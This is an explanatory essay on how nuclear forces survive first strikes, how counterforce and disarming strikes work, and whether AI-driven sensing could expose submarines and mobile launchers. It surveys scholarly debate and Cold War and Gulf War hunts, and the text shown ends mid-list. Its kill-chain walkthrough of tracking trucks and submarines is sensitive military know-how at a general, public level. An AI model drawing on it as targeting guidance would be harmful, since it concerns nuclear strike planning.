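# AI, counterforce targeting and the survivability of nuclear deterrents

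## What makes a nuclear force able to survive a first strike?

Nuclear deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking, or from some other unwelcome act, by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The threat depends on the weapons that would still work after an adversary struck first, so these states work hard to make theirs difficult to destroy. Some put missiles in reinforced silos, some on trucks and some in submarines. Silos are in fixed locations, but trucks and submarines survive mainly because nobody can find all of them. Machine learning, a form of artificial intelligence, is suited to picking out a few faint objects from a mass of sensor data, and if it worked well enough, hiding would no longer protect the trucks and submarines.

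A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that writers on deterrence had barely explored the difference between being able to strike first and being able to strike second. A February 1959 commentary in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also titled *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, concluded that a state should measure its deterrent by what would be left of it after an attack. This was presidential policy by 1961, when John F. Kennedy's budget message, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), required that enough retaliatory forces survive a first strike, get through the attacker's defences and inflict unacceptable losses.

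A force that cannot survive a first strike can be worse than useless, because it may invite one. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a teaching lecture, gives a pre-nuclear example. In 1941 the United States stationed B-17 bombers in the Philippines to deter Japan and parked them in lines so they could take off quickly. This made them an excellent target, and Japan struck first.

When two states both have a second-strike capability, neither can attack the other without risking its own destruction. Strategists call this mutual vulnerability, and the usual theory is that it prevents wars or at least keeps them small. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that contests between nuclear powers therefore depend less on who has more weapons or a bigger economy and more on who will run the greater risk. There are things the United States cannot make Russia do,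 even though the American economy is some fifteen times the size of Russia's.

The political scientist Robert Jervis and others called this change the nuclear revolution. Sceptics reply that better weapons and sensors are weakening its foundation. D'Ambruoso (2023), in *The restraining effect of nuclear deterrence*, grants that they may be right about some of the technology but denies that it has changed how leaders behave; the United States, for example, has not tried to disarm North Korea. This is a fair point, but the record of restraint is weak evidence of what a leader would do with a strike that was nearly certain to work, because no leader so far has had good reason to feel sure of destroying an opponent's whole arsenal.

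Counterforce means attacking an adversary's nuclear forces and their command systems rather than its cities, though some authors use the word for strikes on any military site. The Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* warns against confusing counterforce targeting with an attempt to disarm, since a state might hit a few silos only to punish or coerce. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the adversary with no nuclear weapons, or too few to deter. An older name for it is a "splendid first strike".

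Damage limitation is a more modest aim. It means destroying enemy weapons before launch or in flight to reduce the harm a nuclear war would do to oneself, and it is a stated purpose of American targeting. In *Optimal Deterrence*, the physicist James Acton argues that it is a bad one, because the remaining damage would be so great that no president would find the war much more acceptable. *Thinking About America's Defense* describes a 1960s study in which Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general, compared everything the United States could buy to limit damage, from offensive missiles to fallout shelters. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of it for less money by enlarging its attack. American policy then shifted towards protecting the second strike.

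### Ways of protecting the weapons

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, political scientists who think nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy, list three basic protections in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*: hardening, concealment and redundancy. A fourth is getting the weapons off the ground before the strike lands.

Hardening means burying a missile in a reinforced silo so that only a close hit will destroy it. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows roughly with the cube root of its explosive power. Halving the miss distance therefore helps an attacker about as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful, so hardened silos are more vulnerable to gains in accuracy than to gains in power. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, point out that one missile with several independently aimed warheads can threaten up to ten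 silos, and if those silos also hold multi-warhead missiles, the side that fires first can destroy many more warheads than it uses. Putting a single warhead in each silo, as the United States now does, removes this advantage because the attacker must use at least one warhead to destroy one.

Concealment works best at sea. A ballistic-missile submarine, or SSBN, is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles, and it can stay submerged for months in an ocean that radar cannot penetrate. Modern SSBNs are quiet enough that, according to Winter-Levy, they sometimes collide because neither detects the other. In port, however, they are no better hidden than missile silos. To defeat their concealment at sea, an adversary would need to detect them in the open ocean, or pick them up as they leave port and track them continuously.

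The equivalent on land is the mobile launcher, a truck or train that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Crews hide it under netting or bridges or in tunnels, and move it in short bursts at night or in thick cloud. Acton points out that possible shelters are everywhere, since anything that blocks the view from above will do. If launchers move between shelters while no satellite or drone is overhead, the attacker's information about their locations becomes outdated during a conflict. Continuous surveillance would defeat this tactic. An attacker with enough warheads could also defeat it to some extent by destroying every place a launcher might have reached.

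Redundancy means having many weapons of different types. Acton considers having more weapons than an adversary can destroy the most reliable protection, and this is one explanation for China's current build-up. However, the attacker can also build more weapons. Variety makes a first strike harder in another way, because a method for finding submarines would not help an attacker find missile trucks in a forest.

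Bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, so their survival depends on taking off before the attack arrives or scattering to more airfields than the enemy can cover. A surprise attack can prevent both. In 2025 a non-nuclear Ukrainian drone attack damaged several of Russia's strategic bombers at their bases. Missiles can also leave early through launch on warning, which means firing on evidence of an incoming attack before its warheads land. Most land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between Russia or China and the United States, which is just long enough to allow this. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads sit on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. An attacker can prevent or outpace early launch by disabling the warning sensors, or by firing from submarines close to the coast to shorten the warning. Launch on warning also leaves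 a leader only minutes to decide, and the warning may be false.

States mix these protections differently. The table follows Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026.

| State | Missiles on land | SSBNs | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Silos | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Silos and mobile launchers | Yes | Yes |
| China | Silos and mobile launchers | Yes | Yes |
| France | None | Yes | Yes |
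| United Kingdom | None | Yes | None at present |
| India | Land-based missiles | Yes, with occasional patrols | Yes |
| Pakistan | Land-based missiles | No | Yes |
| North Korea | Mobile launchers | None operational | None listed |
| Israel | Land-based missiles | No, though diesel-electric submarines may carry nuclear cruise missiles | Yes |

Kristensen and Korda list the Indian, Pakistani and Israeli missiles only as land-based, but other analysts generally consider them mobile. A "yes" can also overstate how survivable a force is. The United Kingdom has four SSBNs, but one is always in overhaul and the country promises only that at least one is on patrol, so a surprise attack in peacetime might leave a single boat with about forty warheads. Pakistan and Israel are thought to store their warheads apart from the launchers, as China does with most of its warheads. This lowers the risk of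 accidents and unauthorised use, but it also gives an attacker depots to target.

### Three routes to defeating retaliation

An attacker can prevent a second strike without destroying the weapons. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, from 1959, treated a retaliatory force as a system made up of delivery vehicles that survive and can get through the enemy's defences, centres that can still make a decision, and a protected flow of information to and from those centres. A failure in any part could stop the retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who joined Winter-Levy in the 80,000 Hours interview, says an attacker could destroy the arsenal, cut off its command, or intercept the missiles in flight.

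An attacker could try to cut off command by striking nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of attack, decide on nuclear use and pass on orders. Even complete success might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to fire. The commander opens it after judging that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

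The defender has under thirty minutes to detect the launches, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at twenty times the speed of sound, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads. Lalwani thinks American defences would probably stop a lone missile but would do far worse against a barrage. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, which is Kent's old problem. Machine learning might help tell warheads from decoys, but the defender would have to train it on observations of the adversary's missile tests, and an adversary who knows this can stage misleading tests.

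The routes can also support one another. According to Acton, China and Russia worry that American missile defences could intercept whatever survived a counterforce strike, and a few dozen surviving missiles are much easier to stop than several hundred. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyberattack on NC3 might be most useful for gaining time while other forces hunt submarines and launchers. An attacker who falls somewhat short on each route might therefore still succeed overall. But each added operation can also fail or alert the victim.

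### The kill chain, for one truck and one submarine

Military planners break an attack into six steps, the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

Suppose a mobile launcher has left its garrison during a crisis. To find it, the attacker needs a sensor over the right area, perhaps a radar satellite, which can make images through cloud and at night, and an analyst or program must notice the truck in the image. To fix its position, the attacker must get exact coordinates and rule out a timber lorry or a decoy. Most of the difficulty is in tracking the launcher, because the satellite passes out of range and the crew can use the gap to drive under a bridge. The attacker wants custody, meaning unbroken knowledge of the target's location from detection until a weapon arrives.

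Targeting is the choice of weapon and aim point, and engagement is the weapon's journey to the target. A truck doing 40 kilometres an hour during a half-hour missile flight could end up anywhere in a circle of 20 kilometres' radius, or about 1,260 square kilometres. With ten minutes between the last sighting and the impact, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Real roads would make both areas smaller. Winter-Levy says most unclassified models assume that the attacker simply bombards the area with nuclear warheads, so the number needed for each truck depends on the size of the circle. Finally, to assess the strike, the attacker has to learn, in time to shoot again, whether the missile was destroyed.

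An attacker must follow the same steps against an SSBN, but finding one mostly means listening for it. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the sea distorts it. A faint tone picked up at one listening post may reveal the submarine's direction but not its distance, so locating it usually takes several sensors or some manoeuvring. Tracking can go on for months, as British patrols have reportedly lengthened to between 150 and 200 days. Whatever follows the submarine has to keep up, stay quiet and report home, but covert underwater communication has a short range. A vessel close behind could attack with a torpedo in minutes. With a missile fired from far away, the submarine, like a truck, can move before the missile arrives. If the sounds stop after an attack, the attacker must decide whether the submarine has sunk or is staying quiet.

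Doing this to one weapon is difficult but imaginable. A disarming strike has to do it to nearly all of them, because one surviving submarine can carry so many warheads. Winter-Levy puts the maximum at 200. Kristensen and Korda's figures imply that an American submarine more usually carries 80 to 100, on twenty missiles with four or five warheads each. Either load could devastate many cities.

A first strike also has to hit almost every target at once, because the first explosion warns the defender, who could launch silo missiles and move mobile launchers within minutes. The attacker therefore needs accurate tracks on all the targets at the same moment, and weapons with quite different travel times must arrive together. If the attacker loses track of one submarine an hour beforehand, it can wait to find the submarine again while its other tracks become less accurate, or strike without destroying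 it. Even if the chance of destroying each target is high, the chance of destroying dozens together is poor, and nobody can rehearse the operation on the real targets.

### Four things "AI" can mean here

Arguments about AI and deterrence slide easily between four technologies that bear on different parts of this problem.

One application of AI is recognition software, which helps find and fix targets by picking out a launcher in an image or a submarine's tone in background noise. Winter-Levy calls this in many ways a proven application, since the United States probably gathers more data than its analysts can digest, and states that parade their launchers through the capital provide images for training the software. But the software can't detect a truck-mounted launcher if no sensor was pointed at it.

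Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of what objects are present and where they are. For a submarine, it might combine sonar, the slight magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, radar images of a wake on the surface, and intercepted signals, none of which is convincing alone. Fusion matters most for tracking, where it could maintain an estimate of the target's position between sightings.

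AI can also steer uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs), which are drones that are remotely controlled or autonomous. Radio hardly reaches a submerged drone, so a UUV searching for a submarine and then following it has to make most of its own decisions. Better software would help with this, but it would do much less to overcome the limited endurance of most UUVs.

The last meaning is AI as a researcher and engineer that designs new sensors, drones or interceptors and makes them cheaper to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) forecasts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten, and that a country with a lead could build the means of a counterforce strike faster than its rival could build countermeasures. Both parts of the forecast would have to come true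 to overturn Kent's conclusion, which rested on relative cost. A tenfold saving for both sides would not change that conclusion, but a saving that only one side had, even for a few years, could reverse it.

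## Why do some scholars say disarming strikes are becoming possible?

Well before AI had much part in the debate, Lieber and Press were arguing that nuclear arsenals had become vulnerable. In 2006 they took the models that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was hopeless, applied them to modern American weapons, and found that a first strike could destroy even Russia's arsenal, as they recall in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016). They generalized the argument in a 2017 article, *The New Era of Counterforce*, which they reworked as a chapter of their 2020 book, *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. A short version for physicists, *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (2018), sets out three premises: accurate missiles have made hardening ineffective, better sensors are eroding concealment, and cuts since the Cold War have weakened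 redundancy by leaving fewer targets.

These scholars argue that rich states can still protect their weapons, at considerable cost, but that poorer states with technologically advanced enemies will struggle. In *Comments on "The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability"*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2017) noted that this was more cautious than their position in 2006, when they wrote that Russia's leaders could no longer count on a survivable deterrent. He suggested that they may have changed their minds because Russia was sending more of its submarines to sea and more of its missile trucks into the field.

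### Accuracy against hardening

During the Cold War, an attacker who wanted to be sure of destroying a silo had to aim more than one warhead at it, but one warhead's explosion could destroy the next, a problem called fratricide. Warheads aimed at the same silo had to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to escape each other's radiation, heat and blast. But six to eight seconds after the first explosion, a dust cloud formed that could wreck anything flying through it. That left time for about two warheads, and if the first one missed, its dust would probably shield the silo from the third and fourth.

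Better guidance has nearly eliminated misses. Missiles can still break down, but a warhead that never arrives raises no dust that could damage the warheads behind it, so the attacker can send extra warheads to make up for failures. New fuses on American submarine missiles also sense whether a warhead is about to overshoot or fall short, and adjust the height of the explosion to compensate. Launch crews can reassign a failed missile's target to another missile within minutes. In Lieber and Press's model, a strike on 200 silos would have left 42 intact in 1985 but could destroy all of them by 2018, though the model assumes the defender doesn't launch on warning.

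Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, points out that accuracy also lets an attacker destroy some hard targets with low-yield warheads exploded high enough to cause little or no fallout. He expects conventional weapons to be used against more of these targets, which might make leaders less reluctant to strike. Conventional weapons are still much less powerful than nuclear ones. In 2016 Lieber and Press put the most powerful American conventional bombs at 3 to 5 tons of TNT and the smallest American nuclear weapon at roughly 300 tons. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly.

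Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald of MIT accepted the technical point about accuracy but doubted that it mattered much. In a 2018 letter, they wrote that only the United States and Russia kept a large share of their weapons in silos, and that everyone had known for decades that silos were vulnerable. Lieber and Press replied that many states also keep aircraft, mobile missiles and command posts in hardened shelters. China has since built large silo fields, which helps Lieber and Press's case. But accuracy doesn't help an attacker who can't locate a launcher that has left its shelter, so most of the argument depends on the sensors.

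### Sensors against concealment

Lieber and Press name five trends in sensing:

- Sensors now sit on more kinds of platform, including aerial and undersea drones, devices hidden on the ground or tethered to the seabed, and spyware in an adversary's computers.
- They collect more kinds of signal, such as the vapours that leak from a distant factory.
- They can watch a place for months, whereas early satellites took snapshots and disappeared over the horizon.
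- They resolve finer detail. The first American reconnaissance satellite could detect objects about 25 feet across, and by 2018 commercial satellites had reached one foot.
- Their data arrives almost at once. Analysts once waited weeks for a satellite to finish a roll of film and eject it.

They work through the case of North Korea. They estimate that American radar satellites could image the roads around its missile bases at least every 90 minutes, and that drones could watch the entire road network continuously. Even so, they call intelligence on targets, especially mobile ones, "the biggest obstacle to effective counterforce".

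Jan Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, thinks readers could come away with an exaggerated idea of how easy mobile launchers are to find. Lieber and Press admit in a footnote that the North Korean result does not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China. Carr and MacDonald object more broadly that every trend on the list favours the hunter. The hiding side will improve too, for instance by jamming sensor networks or attacking satellites, and nobody can say which side is gaining without comparing them. Lieber and Press agree that countermeasures can work, and say this is why they expect rich states to do better than poor ones. They argue that missile crews now have a harder job because they have more radar satellites to avoid and hidden ground sensors to look out for. This is a reasonable reply, but it shows only that hiding takes more effort, and a state could find hiding harder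 every year and still keep enough launchers to deter.

The physicist Alvin Saperstein objected that submarines would survive any attack and that no known physics would let an attacker stop them from retaliating. Lieber and Press answered that the United States had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, and that the submarines it is now building will have to evade whatever sensors exist in thirty or forty years.

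Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas reject this use of history in *New Era or New Error?* (2019). They accept that better listening and data processing helped the United States against Soviet submarines, but deny that further progress must work against American ones, because physics limits what technology can do. They think any serious assessment should begin with the maximum distance at which an enemy could detect an American submarine, which Lieber and Press never estimate. Ludvik likewise thinks the 2017 article shows how vulnerable submarines once were and could be again, but not how vulnerable they are today. The critics seem to be right. The Soviet precedent refutes the claim that submarines are inherently safe, but it is little evidence of how vulnerable American submarines are, because they are much quieter.

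Press's 2023 position is easier to defend. He wrote that whether submarines survive depends on who owns them and who is hunting them, and that a breakthrough could turn the safest part of an arsenal into the most exposed without its owner noticing. That is a good reason to own other weapons too, as he recommends, but it isn't evidence that anyone can find the submarines now. Stefanick (2025) expects new technologies to be more effective at protecting missile submarines than at threatening them over an extended time.

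### Fewer weapons to destroy

The third premise is mostly about the size of arsenals. Russia and the United States have far fewer nuclear weapons than in the 1980s, so an attacker has fewer targets. Press adds that equal cuts no longer protect both sides as they once did. When only nuclear weapons could destroy a hardened site, and it usually took several, a treaty that cut both arsenals reduced the weapons available for an attack as well as the number of targets. Today the same treaty would not limit the conventional missiles and anti-submarine forces that could take part in a disarming strike.

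China, by contrast, is clearly adding targets. In 2016 the political scientist Charles Glaser and the physicist Steve Fetter counted about 45 Chinese missiles able to reach American cities and cited a forecast of slightly more than 100 by 2030. By 2022 the Pentagon expected China to have about 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to *Just Like Yesterday?* (Avey 2023). The earlier figures are for missiles and the later one is for warheads, so they can't be compared directly. The buildup weakens the premise for one of the most important cases, but it also fits the wider thesis, since Lieber and Press predicted in their Belfer Center brief that countries lagging in counterforce technology would resist further cuts.

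### Whether the United States should want this ability

*Should the United States Reject MAD?*, a 2016 article by Glaser and Fetter, addresses the same problem as the later *The New Era of Counterforce*. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the extreme form of mutual vulnerability. Glaser and Fetter ask whether the United States could limit the damage from a Chinese attack, and whether it should try.

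Whether a disarming strike is possible depends partly on how much damage the attacker would accept in return. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, defined assured destruction as killing 20 to 25 per cent of the Soviet population and destroying half of Soviet industry. By later estimates that included fires, 40 one-megaton weapons could kill a fifth of Americans. China's force in 2016 was equivalent to 45 to 90 such weapons, so the United States could have kept retaliation below the Cold War threshold by destroying about half of it. Glaser and Fetter thought American forces could easily do that, but they doubted that the old threshold was a good guide. Retaliation just below it would still kill tens of millions of people.

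Glaser and Fetter concluded that mobile missiles could eventually remove the American advantage, depending on how China operated them and whether the United States deployed systems that could reliably find them. Green and Long replied that damage limitation in a long arms race is far more plausible than this conclusion suggests. Glaser and Fetter had explicitly left out stealthy drones and networked ground sensors, two of the technologies that might matter most.

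However, their main objection, which does not depend on sensors, is that the United States and its allies, especially Japan, have enough conventional strength to keep China from winning a major war, so being able to limit nuclear damage would add little to deterrence. They add that seeking that ability would strain relations with China and could push it towards early nuclear use in a crisis. Lieber and Press respond that the United States will build better sensors and precision weapons for conventional war anyway. They also think counterforce would be extremely valuable if a state such as North Korea began using nuclear weapons during a war. The first reply works well for drones and reconnaissance satellites, which have many uses, but is weaker for a large missile-defence system aimed at China's missiles, because the United States could choose not to build one.

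Ludvik also questions the motive for a disarming strike. Stronger states have considered disarming small nuclear powers in past crises, but none has done it, for reasons that included conventional deterrence, alliances and norms. Lieber and Press think war changes the calculation. In peacetime almost anything is better than starting a nuclear war, but a leader losing a conventional war to a superpower may see escalation as the only way to survive. If the superpower expects this, it would have a much stronger reason to strike first.

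### Why the competition never stopped

Lieber and Press also use their thesis to explain why the superpowers kept up their arms race for decades after each could destroy the other. This is a puzzle for the strong version of nuclear revolution theory, which holds that mutual vulnerability is a durable stalemate in which rivals should compete less hard for extra weapons, allies and territory.

Supporters of the theory have often blamed nuclear competition on military bureaucracies or confused thinking. Glaser and Fetter, for example, say the United States was "overly competitive" in the Cold War and spent huge sums on targeting Soviet forces after it had lost any realistic chance of limiting damage. Lieber and Press think the competition was rational. In Avey's summary of their book, they argue that stalemate is hard to reach and keep, so states have good reason to protect their own forces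 and look for ways to threaten those of their rivals. Avey also reviews three books that give other motives for competition, including the need to reassure allies, few of whom would have believed an American promise to defend them if the United States had settled for nuclear parity.

Craig and Amadae (2021), in *The myth of the nuclear revolution*, grant the technical claims for the sake of argument but dispute the reasoning from history. American planners prepared to win a nuclear war, but when war seemed close over Berlin and Cuba, political leaders made major concessions despite having far more weapons than the Soviet Union. A policy's persistence also doesn't show that it is rational. The United States refused to recognise communist China for thirty years, and most historians now consider that a mistake. These objections are good, but some of the competition may still have been rational.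 Showing this would take evidence about particular decisions, not just the fact of a long arms race.

The history also cannot show that a disarming strike would work. A government might pursue the ability to launch one for decades, even with little chance of success, because success would be so valuable.

### How AI entered the argument

*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes three workshops that RAND held in May and June 2017, each with 15 to 19 participants, to consider the period up to 2040. At the second workshop, one group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that AI could enable a state to track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another group, which included a prominent expert on generative adversarial networks, disagreed. In these networks, one neural network learns to produce fakes that another cannot tell from real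 examples. The group thought that most machine-learning systems were inherently easy to manipulate, so a state could use the same methods to hide its launchers.

Geist and Lohn sorted opinion into three camps. "Complacents" thought the necessary AI was too difficult to build, "Alarmists" thought it was feasible and wanted AI kept out of nuclear war, and "Subversionists" focused on how an adversary might trick it. The workshops collected opinions but ran no tests, and the AI they discussed is now very old. Their lasting contribution is the argument that a tracking system can be destabilising merely by seeming capable, and that one that almost works might be more dangerous than one that works.

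In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that a state worried about its second strike may also be more willing to adopt risky forms of automation in its own nuclear forces.

AI also became more important to the original thesis. In 2018 Lieber and Press mentioned it only in passing. By 2023 Press had made computer processing, including AI, one of five sensing trends and "perhaps" the most important. Meanwhile, Geist had argued in a 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, that AI could also help states hide their forces by deceiving enemy sensors. Press acknowledges the dispute, but replies that finding faint patterns in noise is what machine learning does, and that it will improve with more data on submarines and launchers. He adds that even the sceptics concede that commanders will feel less sure their forces can survive.

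### What evidence about sensing could settle

The disagreement about concealment is empirical, and it would narrow a great deal if outsiders knew how far away modern sonar can detect a quiet submarine, or how long an attacker could follow a missile truck across a country the size of Russia while its crew tried to avoid detection. Testing recognition software against decoys designed to fool it would help decide between Press and Geist. Most of this evidence is secret. Press says only a few offices in the Pentagon can measure the balance precisely, and that even Russia and China are probably unsure how survivable their forces are.

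Better evidence about sensors would not settle how much risk of retaliation is enough to deter. Press describes optimists who think a small chance of losing a city or two would stop almost any leader, and pessimists who want retaliation to be assured even against a desperate enemy in wartime. If the optimists are right, sensors could improve enormously without making a disarming strike attractive. Press says that nearly all nuclear-armed states have built their forces to the pessimists' standard, and that China, long the exception, has begun to do the same.

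## How well have past hunts for submarines and mobile missiles worked?

Most evidence about today's sensors is secret, so the record of earlier hunts is the best public guide to how likely a hunt is to succeed. During the Cold War, the United States hunted Soviet missile submarines and, later, truck-mounted missiles. It hunted Iraqi missile launchers in 1991. Israel hunted Iranian launchers in 2025 and again in 2026, the second time with the United States. None of these hunts tested a disarming strike, because the United States never fired on its Soviet targets and the Iraqi and Iranian launchers carried no nuclear weapons.

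### Soviet submarines

In the 1950s the US Navy began laying strings of hydrophones (underwater microphones) on the seabed and connecting them by cable to listening stations on shore. The network, called the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), used a deep layer of the ocean in which sound travels for hundreds of miles with little loss. In 1961 arrays off the American east coast tracked one of the Navy's own missile submarines, the *George Washington*, to Britain. The next year an array off Barbados picked up a Soviet nuclear submarine as it crossed the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, thousands of miles to the north.

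The early Soviet boats were loud. Their two fast-turning propellers and the machinery mounted directly on the hull gave off steady tones that a listener could pick out from the background. Their missiles could not reach the United States from Soviet waters, so the boats also had to pass through the Greenland gap, which brought them closer to the listeners.

SOSUS gave only a submarine's approximate position. Patrol aircraft then dropped listening buoys in the area, or a quiet American attack submarine waited at the gap and slipped in behind the Soviet boat, where the boat's sonar was weakest. The American submarine then followed, sometimes for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the target again and direct the submarine back to it. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) reports that in 1970 alone, American submarines collided with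 the boats they were trailing at least three times.

The system had gaps even in these good years. Five Soviet submarines sailed for the Caribbean in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The US Navy set up a barrier off Newfoundland too late to catch them, and found them only when they met the ships enforcing the quarantine of Cuba. The weapons also lagged behind the sensors. Until 1972 American attack submarines relied on a torpedo that travelled at about 25 knots, while the newer Soviet boats could reach nearly 30. A crew might follow a target for weeks and still need to surprise it at close range to be sure of sinking it.

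The Soviet Union escaped the barriers by building longer-range missiles. From 1973 its Delta-class submarines carried missiles that could fly 3,500 to nearly 5,000 miles, so the submarines could threaten the United States from the Barents Sea or from under the Arctic ice. The rest of the Soviet navy could protect them in these areas, which strategists call bastions when they are defended this way. Much of the water was also too shallow to have the deep sound layer that SOSUS depended on.

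Under the Maritime Strategy, which Admiral James Watkins made public in 1986, American attack submarines would enter the bastions early in a conventional war and sink Soviet missile submarines over the following weeks. This would shift the nuclear balance before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, and would tie down Soviet attack submarines in guarding the missile submarines. The Navy bought ships that towed long sonar arrays, and temporary arrays that it could lay near the bastions at short notice. It also reportedly learned the timing and tactics of Soviet patrols by tapping Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. At least three times in the 1980s, it sent the whole attack submarine force to sea within days, partly so that Moscow would notice.

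It is still disputed whether the US Navy could have destroyed the Soviet missile submarines in a war. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, said that the Navy knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, and that he felt able to do "something quite serious" to the missile force at very short notice. Nearly all the unclassified studies were pessimistic about the Navy's chances, because shallow water and quieter submarines shorten the range at which a hunter can hear its target. But a spy ring inside the US Navy had told Moscow how vulnerable its missile submarines were, and Soviet exercises shifted from cutting Western sea lanes to defending the waters where those submarines patrolled.

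This is good evidence that the tracking was real, since Moscow had inside information. It is weaker evidence about a war in the bastions, because a prudent navy would guard its deterrent even against a modest threat. Lieber and Press point out that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. But in peacetime the Soviet Union kept 80 to 90 per cent of its roughly 65 missile submarines in port, so only about 7 to 13 were at sea.

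Meanwhile the American acoustic advantage was shrinking. The Navy had expected quiet Soviet submarines since the early 1960s, but for almost twenty years each new class turned out louder than it had feared. The Victor III, which appeared in the late 1970s, was quieter than the Americans had estimated, and the Akula, which followed in the mid-1980s, could evade SOSUS altogether. One participant in the hunts for Akulas recalled that it took the entire Navy to find and track one. Both classes were attack submarines. Soviet missile submarines stayed louder, so the Americans probably kept some advantage over them until the Cold War ended.

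### Soviet mobile missiles

In 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that travelled by road. The SS-24, which travelled by rail, came into service near the end of the Cold War. In July 1985 President Reagan ordered a programme, "on an urgent basis", to enable American strategic forces to attack mobile targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the standard was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force.

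According to Long and Green's reconstruction, much of the effort that followed went into tracking radio signals. An SS-25 launcher travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a support vehicle with a field kitchen, and at least one vehicle of guards, and their crews all had reason to radio one another and headquarters. Analysts could work out roughly where a signal came from by comparing it at several receivers. Satellites alone could narrow the source only to an area several kilometres across, which was too imprecise for an attack but good enough to map where launchers tended to go.

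Reading the messages would have been more useful, if the NSA could break the code. If a crew reported reaching a numbered location, and analysts had learned over the previous months which forest clearing had that number, they would know the launcher's precise position. The terrain also helped, because a vehicle of more than 100 tons can use only certain roads and can rarely leave them.

The other main project was a stealthy high-altitude drone that would fly over Soviet territory and watch the launchers continuously. It was very expensive, and the government cancelled it when the Cold War ended. The Air Force also worked on retargeting its missiles faster. A 1988 analysis found that crews could give ten Minuteman missiles new targets in just under 12 minutes. In that time, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel about another 8 kilometres.

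No one outside the government knows how well any of this worked. Censors blacked out the two pages of the NSA history that deal with mobile missiles. The intelligence historian Matthew Aid has written that the agency intercepted the communications of the SS-24 and the shorter-range SS-20. A Russian officer wrote that intercepted signals had revealed the rail missiles' locations, but he took this from the Western press, so his account is not independent confirmation. Long and Green conclude that the techniques had at least some success, but take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked.

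In the 1950s most analysts at RAND thought the United States could not find the Soviet bomber bases. But American intelligence had by then questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union and had usable targets. Andrew Marshall, a RAND analyst who knew this, complained in 1960 that his colleagues looked like "babes in the woods" to Air Force audiences. This is a good reason to distrust outsiders who declare a target impossible to find. Unlike submarines and mobile missiles, however, airfields do not move, so a location that takes months to establish is still useful.

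Long and Green make a strong case that the US government tried harder, and had better tools, than most scholars supposed. However, the only figure in the public record is a goal. Reaching it would not have disarmed the Soviet Union, because destroying 75 out of 100 launchers would still leave 25 intercontinental missiles.

### The Scud hunt

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers. The missiles were inaccurate and carried conventional explosives, but they put heavy political strain on the American-led coalition. According to Acton's figures, quoted by Long and Green, American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers, but nobody could confirm that they had destroyed any mobile ones. In *Attacking the Mobile Ballistic Missile Threat in the Post–Cold War Environment*, Stanley (2006), an American air force officer, calls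 the effort haphazard and unsuccessful. He adds that if one of the missiles had carried a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, nobody would remember the war as a coalition victory.

Sceptics of counterforce have cited the Scud hunt ever since. Long and Green think it is a poor analogy, for five reasons:

- The United States had done almost no preparation. When the air war began it had not identified the surveyed launch sites or the hiding places.
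- Iraqi commanders sent their orders by landline and courier, which left few radio signals to intercept.
- The hunters flew relatively slow aircraft with conventional bombs. A nuclear missile arrives sooner and can miss by more.
- A Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, so it is easier to move and to hide.
- The coalition was unwilling to risk much. The official Gulf War Air Power Survey noted that the air patrols' tactics were arguably "less than aggressive".

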